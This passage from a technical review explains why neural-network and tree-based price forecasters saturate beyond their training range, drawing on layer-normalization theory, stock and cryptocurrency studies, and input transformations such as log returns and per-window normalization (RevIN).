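where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of those n values. Per-window normalization applies a similar formula to the prices themselves and reverses it on the forecast. Layer normalization acts inside the network, and no later step puts m and s back.

In a layer whose three units compute z, 1 and −z − 1 from the scaled price z, the mean is always 0. As the price rises from 50 to 90, the first unit's normalized value rises from 0 to 0.93. Between 90 and 400 it rises only from 0.93 to 1.19, and it approaches 1.22 at still higher prices. Far from the data, the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to the price, so dividing by it removes nearly all further growth.

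Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed the effect on trained networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, the same idealisation that Xu and colleagues used for straight-line continuation. They proved two contrasting results about the expected output, meaning the average over random starting weights:

- Without layer normalization, there are finite training sets for which the expected output has no upper limit.
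- With at least one such layer anywhere in the network, the expected output is bounded for every training set, however far the input lies from the data.

The proof of the first result assumes that all training inputs lie at angles of less than 90 degrees to one another. Windows of raw prices meet this condition because all their entries are positive. An unbounded output is not necessarily a fault, since the persistence forecast has no upper limit either.

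Both results assume the kernel regime, fully connected layers and training to convergence. The activation function φ must satisfy φ(λx) = λᵏφ(x) for every positive λ and some k above 0.5, as the ReLU does with k = 1. An appendix extends the bound to functions that behave this way only for large inputs, such as GELU. The smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the similarity matrix K_train must also be above zero, which rules out duplicate inputs.

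The proof of the bound relies on an input's similarity to itself, K(x, x). This grows without limit in an ordinary ReLU network, but layer normalization keeps it below some constant C. In the bound that Ziomek and colleagues state, the largest target appears under a square root. That form cannot hold for targets of every size, because doubling all the targets doubles the expected output. A standard argument about kernels, however, gives a finite bound with the correct scaling:

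|E f(x)| ≤ y_max · √(C n / λ_min)

Here n is the number of training examples and y_max is the size of the largest target. Since λ_min cannot exceed C, the bound is at least √n times y_max. With 1,000 training windows and a largest scaled target of 2, the bound is at least about 63 in scaled units, which corresponds to a price of more than 1,300. The theorem therefore shows that forecasts are bounded, but the bound is too high to rule out a forecast of 400.

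In Ziomek and colleagues' toy experiments, the outputs levelled off much sooner than that. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on 100 points from a sine curve, a straight line or a parabola. One version had no layer normalization, and the others had it before both hidden layers, only the first or only the second. They trained each version from five random starts. The networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. The outputs of the others soon levelled off, and where the normalization was placed made little difference. Levelling off is wrong when the target is a straight line, and Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a linear trend should sometimes continue far from the data.

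### Why the guarantee depends on training

Any network that passes its whole signal through layer normalization has a limit on its output, because the normalized values cannot exceed a fixed size. Ziomek and colleagues show in Proposition 3.4 that this limit can be arbitrarily high, even among networks that fit the training data equally well. Their construction adds units with very large constant values, which dominate the standard deviation, making it almost independent of the input.

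For example, a layer could compute the four values 1,000, z, −z and −1,000. Their standard deviation is about 707 for every price from 10 to 400. Layer normalization then divides z by roughly 707, and the next layer can multiply it by 707 again. At a price of 400, this network would return 399.95. It would level off only when z approached 1,000, at a price of around 20,000. The bound on the expected output therefore depends on which weights gradient descent reaches from an ordinary random start.

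The result has limited implications for transformers. Ziomek and colleagues extend the theorem to networks with attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different positions in the input. The extension requires the network to start with a linear layer followed by layer normalization, to be infinitely wide, and to be trained to convergence. Real transformers have finite width, and many place their normalization layers elsewhere. They also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so can let a higher price bypass the normalization layers inside the network.

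If a transformer instead applies layer normalization just before a linear output layer, it has a ceiling like an LSTM's. A vector of d normalized values has Euclidean length √d, so the forecast can differ from the output layer's bias by at most √d times the length of the weight vector. With 64 values and output weights of size 0.25, the limit is 8 × 2 = 16 in scaled units, or a price of 370. Many versions of layer normalization also include a learned rescaling, which would change this number. Layer normalization is therefore a reason to test a transformer on higher prices, but it does not show that the forecasts will stop at the training maximum.

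### Drifting back to the average

Levelling off need not happen near the highest training value. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that on unfamiliar inputs with many dimensions, networks tend towards the best constant prediction. This is the value that minimises the training loss when the network ignores its input:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

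where L is the loss and the y_i are the N training targets. Under squared error, f* is the mean target. In the worked example it is about 50, so a network that returned to it at a price of 400 would be wrong by 350. A network stuck at the training maximum of 90 would be wrong by only 310.

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. (A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole input.) To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier's score was 0.5 if it could not tell the two apart and 1 if it always could. As the score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the best constant.

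To explain this, Kang and colleagues measured the signals inside the networks. Training inputs produced signals in a small set of directions that matched the weights of the next layer. Signals from blurred, noisy or rotated inputs matched those directions less well, so they shrank from layer to layer. The constants that each layer adds then dominated the output, and together they came close to the best constant prediction. The trend was similar with layer normalization, batch normalization or neither.

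There were exceptions. Adversarial images, which the researchers altered to mislead a digit classifier, produced larger internal signals and moved its predictions away from the constant. In a network that estimated age from photos of faces, blurring moved predictions towards the constant, but scattered noisy pixels moved them towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, and that the noise strengthened this feature.

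A rising price is probably closer to these exceptions than to the main finding, because it makes the values in a five-day window larger but leaves their pattern largely unchanged. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis covers ReLU networks without constants in the hidden layers, and only for input vectors no longer than 1. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the signal in every layer, so the signal does not fade when all the values in a window grow in proportion. Their distance measure is informative only if the targets have a similar distribution in both datasets, but a price rise changes the targets too. The hypothesis gives more reason to worry about windows with an unfamiliar pattern, such as violent daily swings, than about calm windows at high prices.

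### Outputs stuck at the edge of the range

The predictions of convolutional networks can also level off at the highest or lowest target in their training data. Ryczko, Mills and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional neural networks for atomistic systems*, trained networks to predict the distance between two atoms from an image. Distances ran from 1 to 3 ångströms, and some networks were trained on only part of that range. For distances outside that part, these networks predicted a value at the end of their training range.

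The theorems about straight-line continuation in ReLU networks describe inputs that move outward without limit. These networks had ReLU units, but their inputs did not grow in this way. When two atoms move apart, the image still shows two spots of the same brightness, so the target leaves its training range while every pixel value stays within its own. This probably explains why the predictions leveled off instead of continuing in a straight line.

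Gerry, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning delta-T noise for temperature bias estimation*, found a similar contrast between inputs and targets. Their feedforward network estimated the temperature difference across tiny electrical junctions from the conductance, the electrical noise and the average temperature. After training on conductances up to 4 units, it was about as accurate on data with conductances up to 8. A network trained up to 2 units did worse on data up to 4. When the temperature difference was above or below the training range, the network "resists" predicting it, in Gerry and colleagues' words. In price forecasting, the input and the target usually leave the training range together.

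Decision trees have the same limitation. A tree compares the input with a series of thresholds to assign it to a group, then returns the average training target of that group. The thresholds all lie between training values, so every price above the highest threshold ends up in the same group. If the next prices in that group averaged 87 in training, the tree forecasts 87 at a price of 90, 150 or 400. A random forest averages many trees, so it cannot forecast above its highest training target. XGBoost adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The sum can fall outside the range of the training targets, but it is also constant above the highest threshold.

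Ziomek and colleagues compared XGBoost with their networks on a real dataset, using nine chemical and physical properties to predict a measure of structural difference between proteins. They trained the models on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones.

| Model | R-squared, smaller proteins | R-squared, larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with layer normalization | 0.59–0.60 | 0.50 |
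| Network without it | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The plain network lost accuracy partly because it made some extreme predictions, and layer normalization prevented these. XGBoost's output is also bounded, yet it did worst on the larger proteins. Bounding the output can prevent very large errors, but predictions within the bounds can still be inaccurate.

### What decides between a straight line and a plateau

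Whether a forecaster levels off beyond its training range depends on its architecture and its inputs. In a plain ReLU network, the signal can grow in proportion to the price all the way to the output. In an LSTM, tanh limits that signal, and layer normalization removes most of its growth unless the weights or a residual connection preserve it. A tree forecaster predicts averages over groups of training examples, which don't grow with the input price. Even a ReLU network needs at least one input that increases with the target to predict beyond its training range.

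Regularization, the general name for methods that discourage complicated fits, can flatten a forecast even when the architecture allows a straight line. A common form is weight decay, which penalises large weights. Suppose that a forecaster has a single slope s, that persistence fits the scaled training prices exactly and that the developer adds a penalty of λs² to the loss. The prices have a variance of 1 after scaling, so training minimises

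(1 − s)² + λs²

and the best slope is s = 1/(1 + λ). Without a penalty, the forecast at a price of 400 is 400. It falls to about 368 with a penalty of 0.1 and to 225 with a penalty of 1. As the penalty grows further, the forecast approaches 50, which is also the best constant prediction in Kang and colleagues' hypothesis.

In an LSTM, weight decay on the output layer lowers the ceiling. With output weights of only 0.2, the ten-unit network could in principle come arbitrarily close to the highest training price of 90, a scaled value of 2, but that price would also be its ceiling. A penalty strong enough to make the weights even smaller would put the ceiling inside the training range.

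The leveling off is easier to see farther from the training data. At a price of 100, just above the training range, the LSTM in the first table forecasts about 96, and a ReLU network with a slope of 0.98 forecasts 99. At 400, the LSTM forecasts about 150 and the ReLU network about 393. A validation set that ends at 100 would therefore give little warning that the LSTM's forecasts will soon level off.

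## Studies of networks forecasting share and cryptocurrency prices

An LSTM's output has an upper limit, so its forecasts should fall behind a price that keeps rising. Two studies, nine years apart, tested LSTMs on the S&P 500 after it had risen above the training range. The networks' errors were at least twice those of a persistence forecast in the earlier study, but almost equal to them in the later one. Studies of cryptocurrencies, whose prices can triple within weeks, report both outcomes.

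### An index that outgrew its training range

In the earlier test, *Time Series Prediction*, Elliot and Hsu (2017) trained several models on the index's daily closing values from 2000 to 2011 and tested them on 2012 to 2017. The index moved mostly sideways in the training years, with a highest close of about 1,565 in October 2007. It passed that value in spring 2013 and was near 2,500 by autumn 2017, so more than three quarters of the test days were above the training range.

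Their network had one layer of LSTM units followed by a single output unit. These were its mean absolute errors on the test data:

| What the network received | LSTM units | LSTM error | Persistence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | 65.9 | 10.5 |
| Price | 50 | 24.9 | 10.5 |
| Price | 200 | 21.4 | 10.5 |
| Closing minus opening price | 10 | 10.538 | 10.537 |
| Closing price divided by opening price | 10 | 0.00585 | 0.00586 |

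The larger networks had smaller errors on prices, which fits the idea of a ceiling that tends to rise with the number of units. But even the smallest network's forecasts went above its highest training value. A network that forecast 1,565 whenever the index was above that would have been wrong by more than 300 points on average. An error of 65.9 could come from gradual flattening or from a straight line with a slope about 9% off, and an average over the whole test period doesn't show which. Elliot and Hsu do not report how they scaled the prices. They also compared network sizes on the test data, so the figure of 21.4 slightly understates the error to expect on new data.

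The last two rows of the table compare networks tested on the same market and years. A network of 200 units given the price had twice the error of persistence, while one of 10 units given the change during each day matched persistence to within 0.3%. Neither a difficult period nor a shortage of units therefore explains the larger network's error. Matching persistence does not show skill, however, because a network that always forecasts almost no change will score about the same.

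A test on the shares of SunTrust, an American bank, counts against the idea that prices are harder for an LSTM to learn than changes, even inside the training range. The test prices stayed within that range, and a network of only 4 units, working on prices, had an error of 0.599, against 0.573 for persistence. Its forecasts differed from persistence by 0.09 on average. Elliot and Hsu write that other shares also gave better results whenever the test prices stayed in range, but they give figures only for SunTrust.

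The largest error in their paper came from a model that was not a neural network. It was a generalized linear model with a log link, meaning that the logarithm of the forecast, instead of the forecast itself, is a linear function of the latest price. Its root mean squared error was 290.5, compared with about 15 for persistence. Elliot and Hsu write the forecast as a fixed multiple of the latest price, but a log link makes it an exponential curve:

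ŷ = exp(a + b·x)

Over a narrow range, such a curve stays close to a straight line. Suppose it touches the persistence line at an index value of 1,200, so that ŷ = 1,200 · exp((x − 1,200)/1,200). At 1,500 it forecasts about 1,541, which is 3% too high, and at 2,400 about 3,262, which is 36% too high. This model errs in the opposite direction to a saturating network because its forecasts rise faster than the price.

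Elliot and Hsu attribute the divergence to the model's assumption that the market's behaviour does not change over time, but the model's formula alone is enough to produce it. An ordinary linear regression with the same training and test days had an error of 15.17, only 2% above the 14.87 of persistence. The rule that tomorrow's value is close to today's therefore held throughout the test period. The log-link model failed because its curve departed from that rule at high prices. Training and testing it on single years reduced the divergence, and in the best case its error was 8.91, against 8.06 for persistence.

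### A later benchmark in which the networks kept up

The later test, a benchmark by Sitaula and Opitz, used training data from 2006 to September 2021 and test data up to July 2025. The best single-layer LSTM, with 30 units, had a root mean squared error of 54.06, close to the 53.97 of the best simple recurrent network and the 53.16 of persistence. For the averaged forecasts of ten networks, the p-values against persistence were 0.178 for the LSTM and 0.250 for the recurrent network. Sitaula and Opitz attribute the lack of significant differences to low statistical power, since 966 days are too few to detect so small a gap.

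Sitaula and Opitz's figures also limit how far the forecasts can have flattened. The averaged LSTM's mean squared error exceeded that of persistence by 79.5. If the LSTM's departures from persistence were unrelated to the next day's move, they were typically √79.5, or about 9 points. The index was between about 3,600 and 6,400 at the time, so this was at most 0.25% of its value, which is surprisingly little for networks built from tanh units. Sitaula and Opitz do not discuss saturation, so the explanations below are inferences from their set-up and the history of the index.

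The highest close before the test period was about 4,537, and the index was below that for most of 2022 and much of 2023, so roughly half of the 966 test days might have been inside the training range. Poor forecasts on the other half would still have noticeably increased the overall error. A shortfall of 100 points on those days would have raised the root mean squared error from 53 to about 88.

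The count may also be too generous. Sitaula and Opitz set aside the last tenth of the training period for validation, which began around March 2020 by day count. If, as is usual, they did not fit the weights to that part, the highest value used for fitting was about 3,386, from February 2020. The lowest close in the test period was about 3,577, so every test day would have been out of range.

Scaling is a better explanation, because it determines which part of their curves the tanh units operate on. Sitaula and Opitz used standard scaling with constants from the training data. Judging from the index's yearly averages, the training mean was about 2,000 and the standard deviation a little over 800. The test data therefore reached about 5 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest training value was about 3 above it. In Elliot and Hsu's study, the test data reached about 7 standard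 deviations above the mean and the training data about 2. The index had stayed within a narrow range during their training years, so its standard deviation was only about 190 points and the later rise covered many more standard deviations.

Whether a distance of 5 is small enough depends on the output weights. Suppose the forecast follows the curve L · tanh(z/L), where z is the scaled price and L is the ceiling. If 30 units have output weights of 0.5, L is 15, and the forecast at z = 5 is too low by about 0.18 standard deviations, or more than 140 points. Output weights of 2 raise L to 60 and reduce the shortfall to about 9 points, which matches the estimate above, because every unit would then be on the almost straight middle part of its curve. Units that bend at different prices could also offset one another and extend the straight part. Sitaula and Opitz do not report the weights, so readers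 cannot check this from the paper.

They also do not state whether they scaled the target, but they probably did. The best LSTM trained for at most 100 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.001, so its output weights could hardly have grown enough to produce index values in the thousands.

The validation data probably helped as well. The index doubled from its March 2020 low to September 2021, and for much of that time it was above every earlier value. A network whose forecasts levelled off would have scored badly on this data, so the choice among 27 combinations of settings favoured networks that followed the price upwards. Elliot and Hsu report no such validation step.

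The benchmark's five linear models cannot saturate, yet they did slightly worse than the best networks. Any saturation in those networks therefore added less error than the small coefficient errors in a linear regression with the same nine inputs.

### Cryptocurrencies in ordinary months and in booms

Uras et al. (2020), in *Forecasting Bitcoin closing price series using linear regression and neural networks models*, ran many small tests of the same kind. They used daily prices of Bitcoin, Ethereum and Litecoin from November 2015 to March 2020, and of three American shares from around the 2008 financial crisis. They cut each series into overlapping 200-day windows, which they call regimes, starting a new one every 120 days. In each window they trained on the first 160 days and tested one-day forecasts on the last 40. They compared an LSTM with 64 units to a linear regression on the same past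 prices.

The two models had similar errors in most of the 54 windows. The LSTM's error was more than twice the linear regression's in only four. Three of these were the Bitcoin, Ethereum and Litecoin windows whose test days, by day count, ran from 18 April to 27 May 2017, when all three prices rose steeply. The table compares the mean absolute percentage errors in that window with those from a test on the whole series, which used the last fifth of the days, from about May 2019, as test data. All three currencies had peaked in the winter of 2017–18, so prices in the whole-series test stayed within the training range.

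| | Whole series: LSTM | Whole series: linear | Spring 2017: LSTM | Spring 2017: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 2.7% | 2.6% | 8.8% | 3.4% |
| Ethereum | 3.4% | 3.1% | 21.7% | 5.3% |
| Litecoin | 3.5% | 3.4% | 39.5% | 7.5% |

The linear regression's errors also rose in the boom, because daily moves were larger, but the LSTM's rose far more. Adding trading volume as a second input increased the LSTM's errors for Bitcoin and Ethereum to 18.7% and 28.4%, while a linear regression with volume had errors of 3.7% and 5.3%. Volume usually rises sharply in a boom, so the network probably had two out-of-range inputs instead of one.

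The fourth case was Microsoft, where the LSTM had an error of 12.1% and the linear regression 3.7%. Judging by the day count, the test days were in the last quarter of 2008, when the share fell below its earlier prices. Prices below the training range can apparently harm forecasts much as prices above it do.

Uras et al. do not discuss these four windows or report how they scaled the prices, so the link to the training range is an inference from the dates. Overfitting is another possible cause, since they trained 64 LSTM units on only 160 days with 600 passes through the data. But the same set-up nearly matched the linear regression in most other windows, so overfitting alone would not explain why the failures cluster in a boom and a crash.

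A new high did not always cause the LSTM to fail. In the test window from mid-December 2017 to late January 2018, Ethereum rose to about twice its highest price in the training data, and the LSTM's error was 7.4%, compared with 6.0% for the linear regression. In the spring of 2017, the price had risen to more than three times the highest price in the training data.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Review of deep learning models for crypto price prediction*, trained networks on prices from before a boom and tested them on prices that included it. For Bitcoin, the training data ran from April 2013 to December 2018 and the test data continued to June 2021, which includes the boom of 2020–21. The splits for Ethereum, Litecoin and Dogecoin were similar. They trained each network 30 times to forecast five daily prices from the previous six. In a second experiment, they trained on data from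 March 2020 to January 2023, which includes the boom, and tested on the following 15 months.

They report errors in min-max units and do not say which prices set the scale, so their errors cannot be converted into dollars or compared between experiments. They also give no persistence score. But within one experiment and one currency, the ratio of two networks' errors does not depend on the scale. The table gives the ratio of the largest to the smallest average error among six networks: three types of LSTM, a convolutional network, a hybrid of the two and a transformer.

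| | Highest test price as a multiple of the highest training price, first experiment | Largest ÷ smallest error, trained before the boom | Largest ÷ smallest error, trained on the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litecoin | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ethereum | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Bitcoin | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Dogecoin | 40 | 5.6 | 1.2 |

The choice of network mattered far more for Dogecoin than for the other three currencies. Dogecoin had never closed above 2 cents in the training data, and it reached about 68 cents in May 2021. Once the training data included such prices, the choice of network made almost no difference. For the other three currencies, the ratio has no clear relation to how far the price rose. The networks' forecasts differed less after a threefold rise than after Litecoin's return to roughly its old high.

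The ranking of the networks on Dogecoin is hard to reconcile with the theory of the previous sections. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the window both forwards and backwards, had the smallest error, 0.062. An ordinary LSTM had an error of 0.158. The convolutional network had the largest error, 0.343, although it used ReLU units and could in principle have continued in a straight line. If Wu and colleagues took the scale from the whole series, the training prices filled only the lowest fortieth of the interval from 0 to 1. Even a badly wrong slope would then have added almost nothing to the training loss, so training would hardly have corrected it, and the convolutional network's unlimited output would have been of little use.

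While choosing network sizes, Wu and colleagues found the same pattern as Elliot and Hsu. On Bitcoin, the LSTM's test error fell from 0.070 with 20 units to 0.049 with 50 and 0.037 with 100, while its training error fell only from 0.019 to 0.017. Larger convolutional networks did slightly worse on the test data. A ceiling on the LSTM's output that rises with the number of units would produce this contrast. However, Wu and colleagues report using ReLU activations in their networks. If they also replaced tanh with ReLU inside the LSTM, its output had no ceiling and the pattern must have another cause.

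Some published results hide the problem. Mudassir, Bennbaia and colleagues (2020), in *Time-series forecasting of Bitcoin prices using high-dimensional features*, divided Bitcoin's history into three successive periods of 822 days and found mean prices of 365, 1,031 and 7,683 dollars. For their price forecasts, they shuffled the days before splitting them into training and validation sets. A split by date would have put most of the training prices far below the validation prices. Their best model, a combination of several networks, forecast the price 90 days ahead with an error of 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for a baseline built from moving averages.

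Because the data were shuffled, this score is not evidence about future prices. Mudassir and colleagues also applied their 30- to 90-day models to prices after December 2019, which they had kept out of both sets. Although the LSTM had the largest errors on the shuffled data at those horizons, it followed these later prices best. The combined network's forecasts fluctuated most.

### Higher prices or a different market

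During a boom, the price level rises, but daily moves also become larger, trading volume grows and new buyers arrive, so the relation between past and future prices may change as well. None of these studies tested a higher price level while keeping the market's behaviour fixed.

Wu and colleagues attribute Dogecoin's large errors to volatility. Its price was much more volatile in the test period than in the training period. They conclude from the second experiment that training on volatile data improves forecasts. But the boom added both high prices and large price swings to the training data, so either could explain the improvement. The reported errors for Litecoin rose after retraining. Wu and colleagues suggest this happened because the new training data left out Litecoin's large swings before 2020.

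In Elliot and Hsu's test years, and in the spring of 2017, a linear regression fitted to the earlier prices still worked reasonably well at the higher ones. The average next price therefore cannot have moved far from the latest price, and a large conditional shift in that average is unlikely. A subtler change is still possible. For example, a network might have learned during training that prices tend to fall back after three days of gains, and this tendency might have disappeared in the boom. The network's errors would then grow because the market had changed. The linear regression's errors would grow less, because it cannot fully represent such a pattern.

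Elliot and Hsu's comparison of prices with daily changes is the best evidence that the price level itself causes errors, since only the form of the data and the size of the network differed. Some doubt remains because a network given daily changes can match a persistence forecast by predicting changes close to zero, so it would also avoid most of the harm from a shift in market behaviour.

Networks can miss a rally even when they neither receive nor forecast price levels. *The First Deep Learning Failure* (June 2026), by a programmer who publishes as jeromeetienne, describes LSTMs trained on 1,448 four-hour periods of Bitcoin trading. They forecast the logarithm of the price ratio between one period and the next, which does not grow with the price. One of the six configurations forecast no rise in any of the 401 test periods, although Bitcoin was climbing strongly at the time. Average four-hour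 returns are tiny compared with their variation, so a slight downward bias in every forecast could cause this. This is a single case with a single random start, and other configurations did forecast rises, but it suggests that saturation does not explain every missed rally.

The best evidence that market behaviour can stay stable comes from forecasts over much shorter periods. Sirignano and Cont (2018), in *Universal features of price formation in financial markets*, trained a network with three LSTM layers on the order books of about 500 American shares. An order book lists the outstanding offers to buy or sell a share at each price. The network predicted whether the next price change, on average 1.7 seconds away, would be up or down.

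The network was trained on data from January 2014 to May 2015 and tested on 500 other shares. Without retraining, it was about as accurate in January to March 2017 as in June to August 2015. Older data also improved accuracy. On 50 shares, networks trained on 19 months of data were on average 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those trained on only the latest month, and 1.6 points more accurate than those trained on the latest six. If the relation between orders and price changes had drifted quickly, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

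This is evidence against the idea that financial networks soon fail because markets change. It does not contradict the failures on rising prices, because Sirignano and Cont did not test extrapolation to new price levels. Their network's output was a probability, which stays between 0 and 1 however high prices rise. They also pooled hundreds of shares without rescaling them to a common price, so when one share reached a new high, the training data would usually have included other shares at that price.

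## Removing the price level before the network sees it

Several methods remove the price level from the data before it reaches the network. The network then works with numbers that mostly stay within the range of its training data, and a final step adds the level back to the forecast. For example, Elliot and Hsu's LSTM matched a persistence forecast on an index that had risen above its training range, once they gave the network each day's change instead of the price.

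### Differences, log returns and logarithms

If p_t is the price on day t, the three most common transformations are:

difference: d_t = p_t − p_{t−1}

log return: r_t = ln(p_t / p_{t−1})

log price: ℓ_t = ln p_t

Differencing removes the price level, but the differences still grow with the price. A 2% move is 1.8 at a price of 90 and 8 at a price of 400, so a network trained on the lower prices would still receive inputs outside its training range.

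A log return depends only on the ratio of two prices, and for small moves it is almost the same as the percentage change. A rise from 100 to 102 and one from 400 to 408 both have a log return of 0.0198. Using log returns therefore removes the price level and the proportional increase in the size of moves as the price rises. It does not remove changes in volatility. If daily moves increase from 2% to 6% in a boom, the log returns roughly triple.

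Taking the logarithm of the price only compresses the scale. With min-max scaling based on the training data, the log prices of 150, 275 and 400 become 1.23, 1.51 and 1.68, compared with 1.75, 3.31 and 4.88 for the raw prices, so they are closer to the training range but still outside it. A small slope error can also cause a larger forecast error than it does with raw prices. If the training prices have a geometric mean of 45 and the network's slope on log prices is 0.98, its forecast at a price of 400 is about 383, whereas the same slope on raw prices gave 393. Developers also need to transform both the input and the target, unlike in Elliot and Hsu's log-link model.

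*Financial Time Series Data Processing for Machine Learning* (Daniel, 2019) applied the augmented Dickey-Fuller test to SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, from 1993 to 2019. The test's null hypothesis is that a series wanders without returning to a fixed mean or trend, as a random walk does. Rejecting it at the 1% level required a statistic below −3.96. The statistic was −0.23 for daily closing prices and −14.95 for daily returns, so the null hypothesis was rejected only for the returns. This does not show that the returns have constant volatility, because the test does not check for that.

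When a network receives several related series as returns, it loses information about their relative levels, such as whether a share is above its moving average. Daniel therefore recommends scaling each look-back window separately, using the same constants for prices and price-based indicators. To test whether this scaling preserves the relationships within a window, he trained LSTMs with 64 units to recognise simple facts about 20-day windows. With standard scaling of each window, precision was 0.978 for whether the last close was above the close five days earlier, and 0.998 for whether it was above a five-day moving average. These tasks involve no forecasting, so the results show only that the information survives the scaling.

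### Turning forecasts back into prices

To recover a price, the developer reverses the transformation, using a hat for a forecast:

from a difference: p̂ = p_t + d̂

from a log return: p̂ = p_t · exp(r̂)

from a log price: p̂ = exp(ℓ̂)

If the latest price is 400, a network can forecast 408 by outputting a difference of 8, a log return of 0.0198 or a log price of 6.0113. With differences and returns, the level comes from the latest actual price, so a network that outputs 0 reproduces the persistence forecast. A network that outputs log prices has to produce the level itself.

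Converting a forecast log return back into a price introduces a small bias. Under squared error, the ideal forecast of a log return is its mean, which converts to roughly the median of the possible prices, and this is below their average. If the log return is normally distributed with variance s², the average price is exp(s²/2) times the median. With daily moves of 2%, the difference is 0.02% after one day and about 5% after 250 trading days.

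Errors matter more over a long horizon, because the log return over h days is the sum of h daily log returns. If a network overestimates each daily log return by 0.001, the mean squared error of its one-day forecasts rises by only 0.25%, which a developer would hardly notice. But its price forecast is 2% too high after 20 days and 28% too high after 250, so a forecast that should be 400 becomes 514. The random part of the error grows more slowly, to about 9% after 20 days and 32% after 250. Still, a network that forecasts returns has no built-in pull towards the training mean, unlike the earlier price network with a slope of 0.98.

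The network can also forecast the whole n-day log return, ln(p_{t+n} / p_t), in one step, which is one of the targets Daniel lists. This prevents daily errors from adding up, but it leaves less independent data to learn from. A record of 1,000 days contains only 50 non-overlapping 20-day returns.

Removing the level also leaves the average upward drift in place. Daniel trained an LSTM to predict whether SPY would be higher or lower 20 days later, and it predicted "up" for every validation example. It was right 69% of the time because the fund had risen in 69% of those cases. After he removed some of the rises from the training data to make the two outcomes equally common, the network predicted both.

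### Per-window normalization step by step

Per-window normalization removes the level and the size of the moves together. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, proposed the best-known version, RevIN. For a look-back window x of L prices, it has six steps:

1. Compute the window's mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x.
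2. Normalize each price: z_i = (x_i − μ_x) / σ_x.
3. Apply an affine layer, αz_i + β, whose constants α and β are learned in training and are the same for every window.
4. Pass the result to the network, which makes a forecast.
5. Undo the affine layer by subtracting β and dividing by α.
6. Multiply by σ_x and add μ_x to obtain a price.

The table shows two windows at each of these steps, leaving out the affine layer. Its standard deviations use L − 1 in the denominator.

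| | Lower prices | Higher prices |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 100, 102, 104 | 400, 408, 416 |
| Mean | 102 | 408 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 8 |
| Normalized window | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Normalized forecast | 2 | 2 |
| Forecast price | 102 + 2 × 2 = 106 | 408 + 2 × 8 = 424 |

The network receives the same three numbers in both cases, so it must return the same normalized forecast. Some implementations divide by L instead, which turns both windows into −1.22, 0, 1.22.

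Without the last step, the network would have to output 106 in one case and 424 in the other from identical inputs, because the normalized window no longer contains the price level. According to Berthelier and colleagues, an earlier method called DAIN learned how to normalize each window but did not reverse the normalization.

Normalized inputs stay within a fixed distance of zero, however high the price. No value in a window of L prices can be more than (L − 1)/√L standard deviations from the window's mean, which is about 1.8 for five days and 4.2 for 20. Results about inputs that grow without limit, such as the straight-line theorem for ReLU networks, therefore no longer apply when the price rises. Normalized windows can still differ from those in the training data, but only in the pattern of prices within the window.

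The published code, *RevIN (ICLR 2022)*, computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each input feature. If the inputs are a share price and its moving average, this removes the gap between them, which Daniel's shared constants would preserve. A window of identical prices causes another problem because its standard deviation is zero. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but a nearly flat window can still produce erratic values. In their experiments, Berthelier and colleagues discarded windows that were constant because of missing data.

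### Affine equivariance

A forecaster is affine equivariant if rescaling and shifting its input rescales and shifts its forecast in the same way. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, prove this for every forecaster of the form

f(x) = s(x) · g(z) + m(x), with z = (x − m(x)) / s(x)

where m(x) and s(x) are the window's mean and standard deviation, s(x) is above zero and g is any function, such as a neural network. For any a > 0 and any b:

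1. m(ax + b) = a·m(x) + b and s(ax + b) = a·s(x).
2. The normalized window is therefore unchanged: (ax + b − a·m(x) − b) / (a·s(x)) = z.
3. The network therefore returns the same g(z) as before, and reversing the normalization gives a·s(x)·g(z) + a·m(x) + b, which is a times the original forecast, plus b.

In the worked example, a is 4 and b is 0, so the forecast of 106 becomes 424. The proof holds whatever the network has learned, and it covers LSTMs, ReLU networks and transformers. RevIN's affine layer does not affect the proof, because the layer and its reversal are both part of g.

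The other transformations provide only part of this property:

| The network works with | If all prices are a times as high | If all prices are higher by b |
|---|---|---|
| Prices under dataset-wide scaling | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Differences | No guarantee | Forecast rises by b |
| Log returns | Forecast is a times as high | No guarantee |
| Per-window normalized prices | Forecast is a times as high | Forecast rises by b |

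Equivariance does not make a forecast accurate. If the windows and the prices that follow them are all multiplied by four, the network's errors in price units also quadruple, and its percentage errors stay the same.

Bishi and colleagues also checked the property in two released pretrained forecasters, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM. When they doubled a real window of traffic data, Chronos-2's forecast doubled exactly. When they added 1,000 to every value, its mean absolute error changed by 0.78%, which they attribute to bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. The largest relative deviation for TimesFM was below 0.0000002. Adding 1,000 is the harder and more informative test, because doubling a binary number changes only its exponent.

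Chronos-2 also compresses extreme normalized values with the inverse hyperbolic sine and reverses the compression on the forecast. Both steps act on normalized values, so they belong to g. TimesFM keeps running means and standard deviations for successive patches of the window, and these respond to scaling and shifting in the same way.

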